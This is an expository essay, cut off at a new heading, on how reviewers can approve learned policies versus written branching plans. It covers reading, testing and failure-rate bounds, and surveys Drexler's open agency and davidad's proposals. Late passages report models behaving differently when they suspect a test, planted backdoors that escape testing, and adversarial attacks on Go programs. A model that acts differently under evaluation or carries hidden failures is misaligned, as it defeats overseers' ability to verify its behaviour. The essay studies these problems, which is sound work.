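# Approving a Learned Policy Versus Approving an Explicit Branching Plan

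## What does it mean to approve a plan or a policy?

A machine that acts repeatedly, such as an autopilot or a warehouse robot, needs a way to choose its next action. The two main forms engineers use are branching plans and policies. A *branching plan* is a written plan in which the machine acts, observes the outcome, and follows the branch for that outcome to its next action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Engineers have long written policies by hand or computed them as tables, but many are now produced by training. A *learned policy* usually exists only as the weights of a neural network, a long list of numbers that no one can read as instructions. A safety board deciding whether the machine may run can go through a branching plan one branch at a time, but it can't review a network this way, even though the network determines the machine's behaviour just as completely.

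### One drone, described three ways

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describe such a machine with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that may follow when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*. This set can have several members because outcomes are uncertain. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the probabilistic version, the Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each possible next state and a reward to each action. A *state* here means everything about the situation that the controller takes into account at one moment. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run.

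Suppose a drone inspects a bridge. Its controller uses three yes/no features: whether the battery is low, whether the radio link to the operator is lost, and whether the wind is high. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The drone has four actions: inspect, hover, return to base, or land on the spot. Returning or landing ends the run. After each interval of inspecting or hovering, at most one feature has changed.

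A policy table for this drone has eight rows, one per state. A network can do the same job by arithmetic. Let *b*, *l* and *w* equal 1 when the battery is low, the link is lost and the wind is high, and 0 otherwise. The network computes a score for each action, and the drone takes the action with the highest score:

- inspect = 1
- hover = 2*w*
- return = 3*b* + 3*l*
- land = 5*b* + 3*l* + 2*w* − 3

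| Battery low | Link lost | Wind high | Scores (inspect, hover, return, land) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1, 0, 0, −3 | inspect |
| no | no | yes | 1, 2, 0, −1 | hover |
| no | yes | no | 1, 0, 3, 0 | return |
| no | yes | yes | 1, 2, 3, 2 | return |
| yes | no | no | 1, 0, 3, 2 | return |
| yes | no | yes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | land |
| yes | yes | no | 1, 0, 6, 5 | return |
| yes | yes | yes | 1, 2, 6, 7 | land |

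This is about the smallest network possible, a single layer of sixteen numbers, counting zeros. Even so, a reader cannot tell from the formula "5*b* + 3*l* + 2*w* − 3" alone that the drone lands only when the battery is low and the wind is high. The reader has to calculate all four scores in each state and compare them. Practical networks have more layers between the inputs and the scores.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed a full-size policy, a score table for unmanned aircraft with seven state variables, five possible advisories and 120 million discrete states. The table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics, so they trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce its scores. The drone's network above agrees with its table in every state because its weights were chosen to make it agree,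 but training does not guarantee this. With a loss function designed to preserve the ranking of the advisories, the collision-avoidance network kept 90 to 94 percent of the table's turning advisories. It was therefore a slightly different policy, though it did better than the table on most of the simulated safety and operational measures.

### How a policy unfolds into a plan

Running a policy is a short loop. The controller observes the state, performs the action that the policy gives for it, and observes again. Suppose the drone starts with nothing wrong and has a horizon of three decisions. Writing down everything that can happen produces the third description of its behaviour, a branching plan:

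- Inspect, then check.
  - Nothing has changed: inspect, then check.
    - Nothing has changed: inspect.
    - The battery is low: return.
    - The link is lost: return.
    - The wind is high: hover.
  - The battery is low: return.
  - The link is lost: return.
  - The wind is high: hover, then check.
    - The wind is still high: hover.
    - The wind has dropped: inspect.
    - The battery is low as well: land.
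    - The link is lost as well: return.

Each of the plan's thirteen entries copies a row of the table, but only six of the eight rows are used. The drone ends its run as soon as the battery runs low or the link drops, so it never reaches the two states in which both have happened. The other six are the *reachable states*, those that can occur when this policy runs from this starting point. Ghallab and colleagues draw them as a graph, with an arrow from each state to every state that may follow it. Writing out each route through the graph separately gives the branching plan.

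Any policy can be written out as a branching plan once someone fixes a starting state and a horizon. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012) describe the best policy over a finite horizon as a contingent plan with a branch for each situation that might come up.

Not every plan can be written as a policy table. A plan can contain the instruction "hover once, and return if the wind is still high at the next check". No eight-row table can express this, because the drone is in the same state both times and the table has one action for that state. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should try a door twice and then go to another door. An earlier textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), calls the expressive power of policies and decision trees "incomparable", both for this reason and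 because a policy can repeat an action indefinitely, which a finite tree cannot do.

Memory closes most of the gap. If the drone's controller also tracks whether it has already hovered, this fourth yes/no feature expands the table to sixteen rows, and the table can express the instruction. Kaelbling and colleagues describe another solution, the nonstationary policy, which has a separate table for each time step. They note that the best policy over a finite horizon usually needs separate tables, because a sensible last move often differs from a sensible first one.

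### What changes for the reviewer

A plan and a policy that produce identical behaviour can still be very different documents to review. The length of a branching plan depends mostly on the horizon *H*, the number of decisions it covers. With *m* possible observations after each action, the plan has (*m*^*H* − 1)/(*m* − 1) entries, according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). If any of the drone's eight states could follow any action and no action ended the run, a plan for ten decisions would have 153,391,689 entries, while the policy table has eight rows. Under the drone's milder transitions, the plan has 2,045 entries, although its content would fit in six rows.

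Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows in the table, so a controller with 20 such features has 1,048,576 rows. At ten seconds a row, a reviewer would need about 121 days without a break to check them, and 38 years to check the 120 million rows of the collision-avoidance table. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg raised this growth as an objection to "universal plans", which fix an action in advance for every possible situation. With *n* yes/no sensors there are 2^*n* situations, and he used a counting argument to show that a circuit for such a plan will in general need on the order of 2^*n* components. The argument covers arbitrary rules, and he allowed that a rule with enough regularity might have a much shorter description. The 2.4 MB collision-avoidance network is such a description. It solves Ginsberg's storage problem but does little to help the reviewer, who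 now has a file of weights to check instead of the table.

A branching plan can also show consequences that are hard to see in a short table. The row "Wind high: hover" looks harmless, but the plan shows the drone waiting in the wind until its battery runs low, then coming down wherever it is, still in that wind. A reviewer who saw this might prefer to send the drone home at the first strong gust. The table and the transitions together contain the same information, but the reviewer has to work out the sequence of events from them.

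Planners at NASA kept the daily plans of Mars rovers simple for similar reasons. According to Meuleau and Smith, scientists and operations staff had to be able to understand and modify the plans, and there was limited time to simulate each one in detail. NASA also required a finite horizon and no loops. Meuleau and Smith therefore looked for the best plan with at most *k* branch points. The best plan under this limit may be worse than the unrestricted optimum and cannot be better.

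A policy has the advantage of covering situations that a branching plan omits, since the plan has branches only for the outcomes its writers thought possible. If the drone's battery and link failed within the same interval, the plan above would have no branch for it, while the table has a row (return to base) and the network has a score. The people who approved the table may never have looked at that row, however, and the network produces an action for any input, including those its designers never imagined.

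### Branching plans and policy trees

Reviewers often receive a third kind of document, a *policy tree*, which looks like a branching plan but is not one. It is a decision tree that maps the current state to an action. For example, if the drone's battery is low, it lands in high wind and otherwise returns. If the battery is fine but the link is lost, it returns. If both are fine, it hovers in high wind and otherwise inspects.

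These questions all concern a single moment, and the controller starts again from the top at the next decision. But in a branching plan, each fork stands for something that happens during the flight, so the drone's position in the plan serves as a memory of what has happened so far. The policy tree is a compact form of the eight-row table, with only five endings. Like the table, it does not account for waiting in the wind.

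The distinction matters because *distillation*, which trains a simpler model to reproduce the actions of a more complex one, typically turns a network into a policy tree. Someone who approves the tree has seen what it does in each kind of situation, but still has to work out the sequence of events over a whole flight.

Papers add to the confusion by using the terms differently. In *Successor Feature Sets* (2021), a "policy tree" has actions at its nodes and observations on its edges. The machine moves down the tree step by step, so it is a branching plan in the sense used above. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) uses "decision tree" for the whole structure of possible actions and observations over time, and treats a policy as a subset of that tree. Some designs combine the two. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024)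 keeps the memory in a finite-state controller, a small set of internal nodes with a rule for moving between them, and pairs it with decision trees.

### Approval and the evidence for it

Approving a plan or a policy means permitting it before execution, based on evidence about what the machine will do. The timing distinguishes approval from supervision, where someone watches the machine and can step in, and from an audit, which happens afterward. For both plans and policies, the approver also relies on a model of the world, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on what follows it. Ghallab and colleagues warn that no such model is perfect, and that an action may prove impossible or have an effect nobody predicted.

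Evidence for approval can come from reading, testing or proof. A reviewer can read the plan or the table and judge each entry, which takes a few minutes for the drone. A test team can run the controller, in simulation or in the air, and observe what it does in the situations that come up. A computer can sometimes prove a property for all states at once. Proving that the drone never inspects or hovers with a low battery requires checking only four states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted proof as well as simulation because simulations cover a finite number of encounters and cannot guarantee what a network does in the rest. They bounded the network's outputs and then calculated every way an encounter could develop, assuming that the aircraft manoeuvre within set limits. They proved that systems inspired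 by the real one were safe under that assumption. When they loosened the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

Trust in the training process is the least direct kind. A buyer might accept the drone because the manufacturer trained earlier models in the same way and those flew well. Their performance is evidence about the training procedure, and it applies to the new policy only to the extent that the procedure produces similar policies each time.

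### Why the question arises in AI safety

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI require something that people can review before any system acts. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts a single agent that both plans and acts with what he calls an open agency. The single agent's plans are internal, "possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret". In an open agency, generative models produce many rival plans on request, independent evaluators help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The plan has to exist outside the system that produced it, because other components must act on it. Drexler adds that humans may be able to read it too, with caveats, and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

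He does not recommend this for every task. Driving and board games call for fast decisions and suit a single agent, while building a factory or developing a drug involves many skills over a long period. A commenter who defended the model conceded that a plan for nanoscale surgery might run to terabytes of machine instructions, which people could not check themselves, so they would have to leave the checking to other AI systems.

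*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a related proposal that davidad published in December 2022, separates learning a world-model from planning against it and from acting in real time. He thought it much more plausible that people could understand such a world-model than that they could extract what an end-to-end policy knows. At the end of his process, though, stakeholders approve a trained policy. A model-checking program first establishes bounds on the policy's performance, relative to the world-model and a formal statement of what people want. The stakeholders then receive reports on the policy and decide together whether to deploy it. Drexler relies on plans that people can inspect, whereas davidad relies mainly on proof. He called the informal ways humans evaluate outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and had even less confidence in how they evaluate plans. In March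 2024 he added a note that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had made the draft largely outdated, though he still considered the new programme an open agency architecture.

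## What assurance comes from reading a branching plan?

Drexler's open agency depends on people learning something useful from a plan before anyone carries it out. A written plan lets them do several things they can't do with a file of network weights. But in experiments, people who could read a model or a set of rules often missed its mistakes.

### What a reviewer can do with written branches

The simplest check, which requires no knowledge of drones, is that the plan has a branch for every possible outcome of each action and that no outcome matches two branches with different actions. A reviewer who lists the outcomes will notice that the drone's three-decision plan leaves out the case where the battery and link fail together.

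A policy tree built from yes/no questions has no such gaps, since every state leads to exactly one *leaf*, the end of a path, which gives the action. But it can contain dead branches, which no state can reach. If one question asks whether the charge is below 20 percent, and the next question on its "yes" side asks whether the charge is below 30 percent, no state can reach the second "no". The algorithm in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removes dead branches automatically by comparing each question with the ones above it and with the range of values each variable can take. A reader cannot check a network's weights for gaps or dead branches.

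A reviewer can also judge the action a plan prescribes for a situation that has never occurred. A pilot can object to the rule "if the battery is low and the wind is high, land" before any drone has flown in those conditions, and the objection applies to every state the branch covers. To check a learned network, someone has to think of a situation, feed it in and look at the output, which shows the network's action for that input only.

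A single branch is also easy to change. Suppose the safety board wants the drone to return home as soon as the wind rises, instead of hovering. In the policy table, this means changing one word in one row. In the network, the score for returning is 3*b* + 3*l*, and the obvious fix is to add 3*w*, so that in high wind alone returning scores 3 and hovering scores 2. But this changes what the drone does in other states. If the battery is low too, returning now scores 6 and landing scores 4, so the drone heads home where it used to land. It no longer lands when all three things have gone wrong, either (9 against 7). The drone will meet these states less often than before, because it no longer waits in the wind, but it can still meet one if the battery runs low just as the wind rises. Raising the wind weight in the landing score from 2 to 5 repairs both rows, but the editor has to recalculate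 all eight to be sure of that.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) use this advantage in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, converting policy trees into Python programs that an expert can correct by hand. Paleja and colleagues studied 50 people who played a cooperative cooking game with an AI teammate. Participants who could edit the teammate's tree between rounds did better than those who could only read it. But black-box teammates did better still, and a simple hand-written strategy beat every learned teammate.

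After an accident, an investigator can trace an action to the branch that the board approved. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) works through an example with a simulated moon lander. Its vertical velocity is −0.58, below the tree's first threshold of −0.05. Its angular velocity is −0.05, below the next threshold of 0.02. The vertical velocity is also below −0.1, so the tree's action is to fire the main engine. The choice makes sense because the lander is falling and the engine slows it. An investigator could replay the same state through a network and get an action, but would find no approved branch to compare it with.

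Tracing is much less useful when the features have no names. Qian and colleagues use a tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man that first tests whether "F13", one of sixteen numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, is at most 0.81. A reader can follow the path to its leaf but cannot judge whether the move there is good. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that not every part of a model with anonymous features like these can make sense to a person.

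### Following one decision and grasping the whole model

Lipton uses the term *simulatability* for a person's ability to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. He points out that this could depend on the length of a single pass through the model or on the model's total size. These can be very different for a tree, because each extra level of questions adds one step to a path but can double the number of leaves. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million leaves. A person could work out any single decision in a few minutes and still have no idea what the tree does in general. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its trees because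 it requires that a person can inspect the entire model at once.

An accident investigator can manage with just the path the machine took, but a board that approves the policy in advance needs the whole tree because it doesn't know which paths the machine will take.

A binary tree with *K* leaves has 2*K* − 1 nodes, so a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. Assuming a reviewer spends one minute on each leaf, reading the whole tree takes six hours and 25 minutes. If the tree is balanced, following one decision takes at most nine questions. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people took 9 to 15 seconds to classify an object on a simulated radar display by following a decision tree. At that speed, following every path in the 769-node tree once would take between 58 and 96 minutes, with no time to consider whether the action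 at the end of each path is right. A safety board can spend six hours on a review, but a tree a hundred times larger would take one reviewer about 16 working weeks.

### Sensible leaves and bad sequences

Reading all 385 leaves reveals what the controller does at any one moment, but not which leaf will follow which over a whole run.

Suppose a drone's plan has one rule to shelter behind a bridge pier when the wind is high and another to go out and inspect when the wind is calm. The air behind the pier is always calm, so on a windy day the drone shuttles in and out until its battery runs low. Each rule is sensible on its own, so to find the fault, the reviewer has to work out what the drone's sensors will read after it moves.

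Checking the leaves in pairs would catch this loop, but 385 leaves make 148,225 ordered pairs, which would take 103 days of continuous reading at a minute each. Many of those pairs can never occur. To rule them out, the reviewer needs a model of what each action does, which the tree doesn't contain. A reviewer of a branching plan doesn't have to work out the sequences, because the plan already lists them.

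Qian and colleagues report a rule that looked right at one moment but failed over a full run. They fitted a linear equation to the actions of a trained moon-lander policy. In their example state, the equation gives 2.02, which rounds to action 2, firing the main engine, and that is a reasonable action. Over whole landings, the equation's errors accumulated and the lander crashed, scoring −258 percent of the original policy's score.

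### Do people catch mistakes in models they can read?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the formula gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

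In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, had the same result.

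The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted participants from how odd the apartment was, so they tested 800 more people and warned some of them about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who were not warned, seeing the formula again led to worse corrections of the model, but it made no significant difference among those who were.

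The participants were members of the public judging one case at a time, and a safety board with weeks to study a plan might do better. The researchers themselves designed the trap by reading the formula for inputs that would break it. They saw that a fixed $350,000 per bathroom would give an apartment with too many bathrooms an absurd price. For people using the model case by case, the benefit of reading it remains hard to detect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a newer experiment on forecasting bike demand, in which the average error was 108.75 with a visible model and 115.90 with a black box, not a significant difference.

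Decision trees may be easier to read than formulas. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what three small models would output, first for a given input and then after a slight change to it. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would score about 50 percent on each question. The results below are for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

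| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The network had only three nodes in its hidden layer, yet some people spent more than half an hour on it, and on the changed input they did no better than chance. Participants did much better with trees, but more than a third still made at least one mistake with a tree, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

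In this study, an answer was correct if it matched the model's. Qian and colleagues used a similar test with 50 people, who worked out a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states and then rated how much they trusted it. Nobody had to say whether the action was good. Some work on readable policies involves no human readers. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, counts leaves instead, and acknowledges that controlled user studies "remain necessary".

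In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a task closer to what a safety board does. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, with written rules that limited how one team could move. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. On average, they got 45 percent right. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it could have expected to get 50 percent.

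Participants leaned towards approval, and when the rules allowed a losing plan, they missed it more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues think people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the rules appeared as logical formulas, indented English or decision trees. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

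The participants were new to the task and had only a small payment at stake, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real approvals. But the rules were also far simpler than most mobile robots would need. The researchers suggest showing readers some example runs next to the rules. They also suggest asking which of several rule sets is valid, so that approval is no longer the easy answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides some later support for showing events in order. People approved 55.0 percent of an AI agent's unsafe proposals with a conventional interface and 32.5 percent with a chronological log.

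### What reading cannot supply

A reader can only check a plan in the terms its writers chose. The drone's table has a row for every combination of battery, link and wind, so it passes any test of completeness. It has no row for ice on the rotors or a maintenance worker hanging from the bridge, because the controller doesn't take these into account. If the worker is there on a calm day, and the drone has a full battery and a good link, it follows the row for normal conditions and flies in to inspect. A reviewer who knows bridges may think of the worker, but the table's eight rows won't prompt them to.

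Reading a plan also can't establish whether it is right about what its actions cause. Lipton describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave those with asthma a *lower* risk. This was accurate for the patients in the data, because those with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, patients with asthma would have received less treatment, and the prediction would have stopped being true. A doctor who read the model might well have objected to the asthma rule on the basis of medical knowledge, but a reader without that knowledge would have seen a clear rule that fitted the records.

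The drone's plan contains a similar assumption. The branch "The battery is low: return" makes sense only if a drone with a low battery can still reach its base. The reviewer can't learn whether it can by reading the branch, because that depends on the remaining charge, the distance and the wind along the way, which someone has to measure.

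## What can testing show about states the policy never visited?

The drone's written plan doesn't establish whether a "low" battery holds enough charge to get home. A team can find out by running the battery down to that threshold and sending the drone home from the far end of the bridge. Test flights also show decisions in sequence, so on the first windy day they would reveal the loop behind the bridge pier, which is easy to miss when reading the rules separately. But a flight cannot show what the drone would have done in a state it never encountered.

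### Two networks with the same test record

A test run visits the states that the policy's actions lead to in the environment the test team has set up. The policy's *state distribution* is how often each state occurs under those conditions, and a set of test runs is a sample from it. For the bridge drone, the sample can contain only the six reachable states, never the two in which the battery is low and the link is lost.

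Suppose a second manufacturer trains a network for the same drone. Its score for landing is 5.5*b* + 4*l* + 1.5*w* − 3 instead of the first network's 5*b* + 3*l* + 2*w* − 3, and the other three scores are identical. The two networks choose the same action in all six reachable states. But when the battery is low and the link is lost in calm air, which is not one of those six states, the first network scores 6 for returning and 5 for landing, so the drone flies home. The second scores 6 for returning and 6.5 for landing, so the drone lands on the spot, which may be in the river if it is under a bridge.

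The two networks would produce identical records even after a million test flights under the same conditions. Their difference would matter if a single fault drained the battery and cut the radio within the same interval. With four possible actions in each of the two unvisited states, 16 different policy tables fit the test record. If a controller with four actions has 20 yes/no features and its tests visited 10,000 of the 1,048,576 states, 4^1,038,576 tables fit.

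Testers of the small drone can feed the two missing states to the policy and look at its output. For a larger controller, they have to choose which states to try, and fuzzing and coverage measures help them choose. Retraining can also lead a policy into states it hadn't visited before. If a later version of the drone waits when its battery is low, the link can drop while it waits, and the earlier flights contain no evidence about what it does next.

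### Assumptions that extend the evidence

To conclude anything about unvisited states, an approver has to add an assumption to the test results. One possible assumption is smoothness, which means that the policy treats similar states alike. This is often reasonable for a network's scores, but the drone takes the highest-scoring action, which can change between two nearly identical states. Such a change may be intended, as when a drone keeps inspecting at 20.1 percent charge but heads home at 19.9 percent. Even where smoothness holds, the tested states have to be close enough together to cover the rest. Testing ten values per variable takes 10 million combinations for a controller with seven variables, like the collision-avoidance system, and 10^20 for one with twenty.

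An approver might assume instead that each state will occur as often in use as it did in testing. This implies that the drone will seldom reach the unvisited states, since otherwise some of them would probably have appeared in a long series of tests. But it doesn't show what the policy would do in any particular unvisited state.

Knowing how the policy was trained can also help. If the developer's simulator often cut the link and drained the battery together, and penalised landing in water, the second network's mistake would be unlikely. But the approver is then relying on a theory of what training teaches, and such theories have failed in some simple cases.

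### How much a clean record proves

Assuming that conditions stay the same lets us calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose each run fails independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent, because any higher rate would make a record without failures less likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. It is about 1 percent after 300 flights without a failure and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. One failure among the *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

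The bound covers every cause of failure that can occur under the test conditions, including causes nobody thought of, which reading the plan cannot do. But it does not identify where the remaining failures are, and the two drone networks would have exactly the same bound. Testers can also easily overcount *n*. A thousand decisions within one flight count as one run, and 300 flights on the same calm afternoon are not independent because they share the same weather. If the developer retrains the policy after a failure, the count for the new policy, strictly speaking, restarts from zero.

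*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

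This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve around 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to prove safety with respect to deaths before putting the cars on sale.

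### The driving record by 2026

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. That is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

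This category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it is not the death-free record needed to apply the 275-million-mile figure. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few to show much either way. The evidence on injuries is now strong, which was possible according to the 2016 arithmetic, but the evidence on deaths alone is still limited.

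The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, did an outside check of Waymo's crash record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers used written crash reports to judge which incidents a human driver would have reported, and relied on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

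Such differences between cities are a reason for caution about places where the cars have not driven. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of its cities had appreciable snowfall. Even many miles of driving in Phoenix provide little direct evidence about snow-covered roads. Analysts also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, restricts its results to the driverless vehicles studied.

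Waymo's crash figures also could not have informed the approval of its first driverless miles, because they did not exist yet. Waymo describes the figures as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

Engineers disagree about how useful the mileage calculation is when its assumptions rarely hold. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, concedes that the assumption that conditions stay the same is normally wrong. It defends the calculation as a way to catch overly optimistic claims, since a claim that would fail even under ideal conditions cannot be sound. It also argues that engineers should ask how much the driving adds to what they could already justify from other evidence.

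### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has much stricter targets than road traffic. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. Running ten units at once would shorten the wait to 114,155 years, and they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

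Simulation makes extra copies cheaper, and it can also speed up testing for systems that receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input per day would need only 1.32 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. But flight control handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that rate would save no time. A person or program also has to check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

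Another possible shortcut is to have several programs vote. Suppose three separately written versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that two of them fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. But suppose a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might take this as proof of independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

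### Policies that did well in one setting and failed in another

The best-known demonstration with a learned policy uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They reached the end competently, but when the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents could miss it and run on to the end.

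On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" lead to the same place and earn the same reward, so more tests on such levels cannot show which goal the agent learned. If an agent completed 100,000 of these levels without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.003 percent, but that bound would not apply to levels with the coin somewhere else. When a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose, the error is called *goal misgeneralization*.

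When the same researchers trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in different shares of the levels, the error became much less likely as that share increased. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. A little variety was enough in this game, but the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. A developer who doesn't know which coincidences the training environment contains cannot deliberately remove them.

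*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy. The researchers let an agent keep learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without telling it when it had earned a reward, and they report that it learned the intended goal. But this creates a new problem for an approver, because the resulting policy is different from the one tested earlier.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering it into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The method also worked against other Go programs with no further training, so the programs shared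 a weakness, like the one that undermines voting.

In Go, the opponent is part of the environment and influences which states occur. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and its strength in ordinary games is evidence about the positions that arise in those games. A failure rate of one in a million does not protect a policy against an opponent who can bring about the failure every time.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, in which stones form a closed ring. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result with newly trained adversaries. One of them beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games, with KataGo's search limited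 to 512 visits, a measure of how much it looks ahead before each move. This adversary repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, without using ring positions. Further search by KataGo weakened the new attack more than it weakened the ring attacks, so extra computation was a partial defence. The added training positions had not made the program safe against an opponent that could look for other weaknesses.

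In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a failure in a model so that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it.

Language models raise further difficulties. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appeared to be weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. Models can also recognise a test, though suspecting one need not change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that such a suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate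 of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

If a model can recognize tests, then looking like a test is a feature of the state. Many test runs may therefore miss the states without that feature, which make up much of ordinary use. More test runs do not help unless the testers can make them look like real use.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

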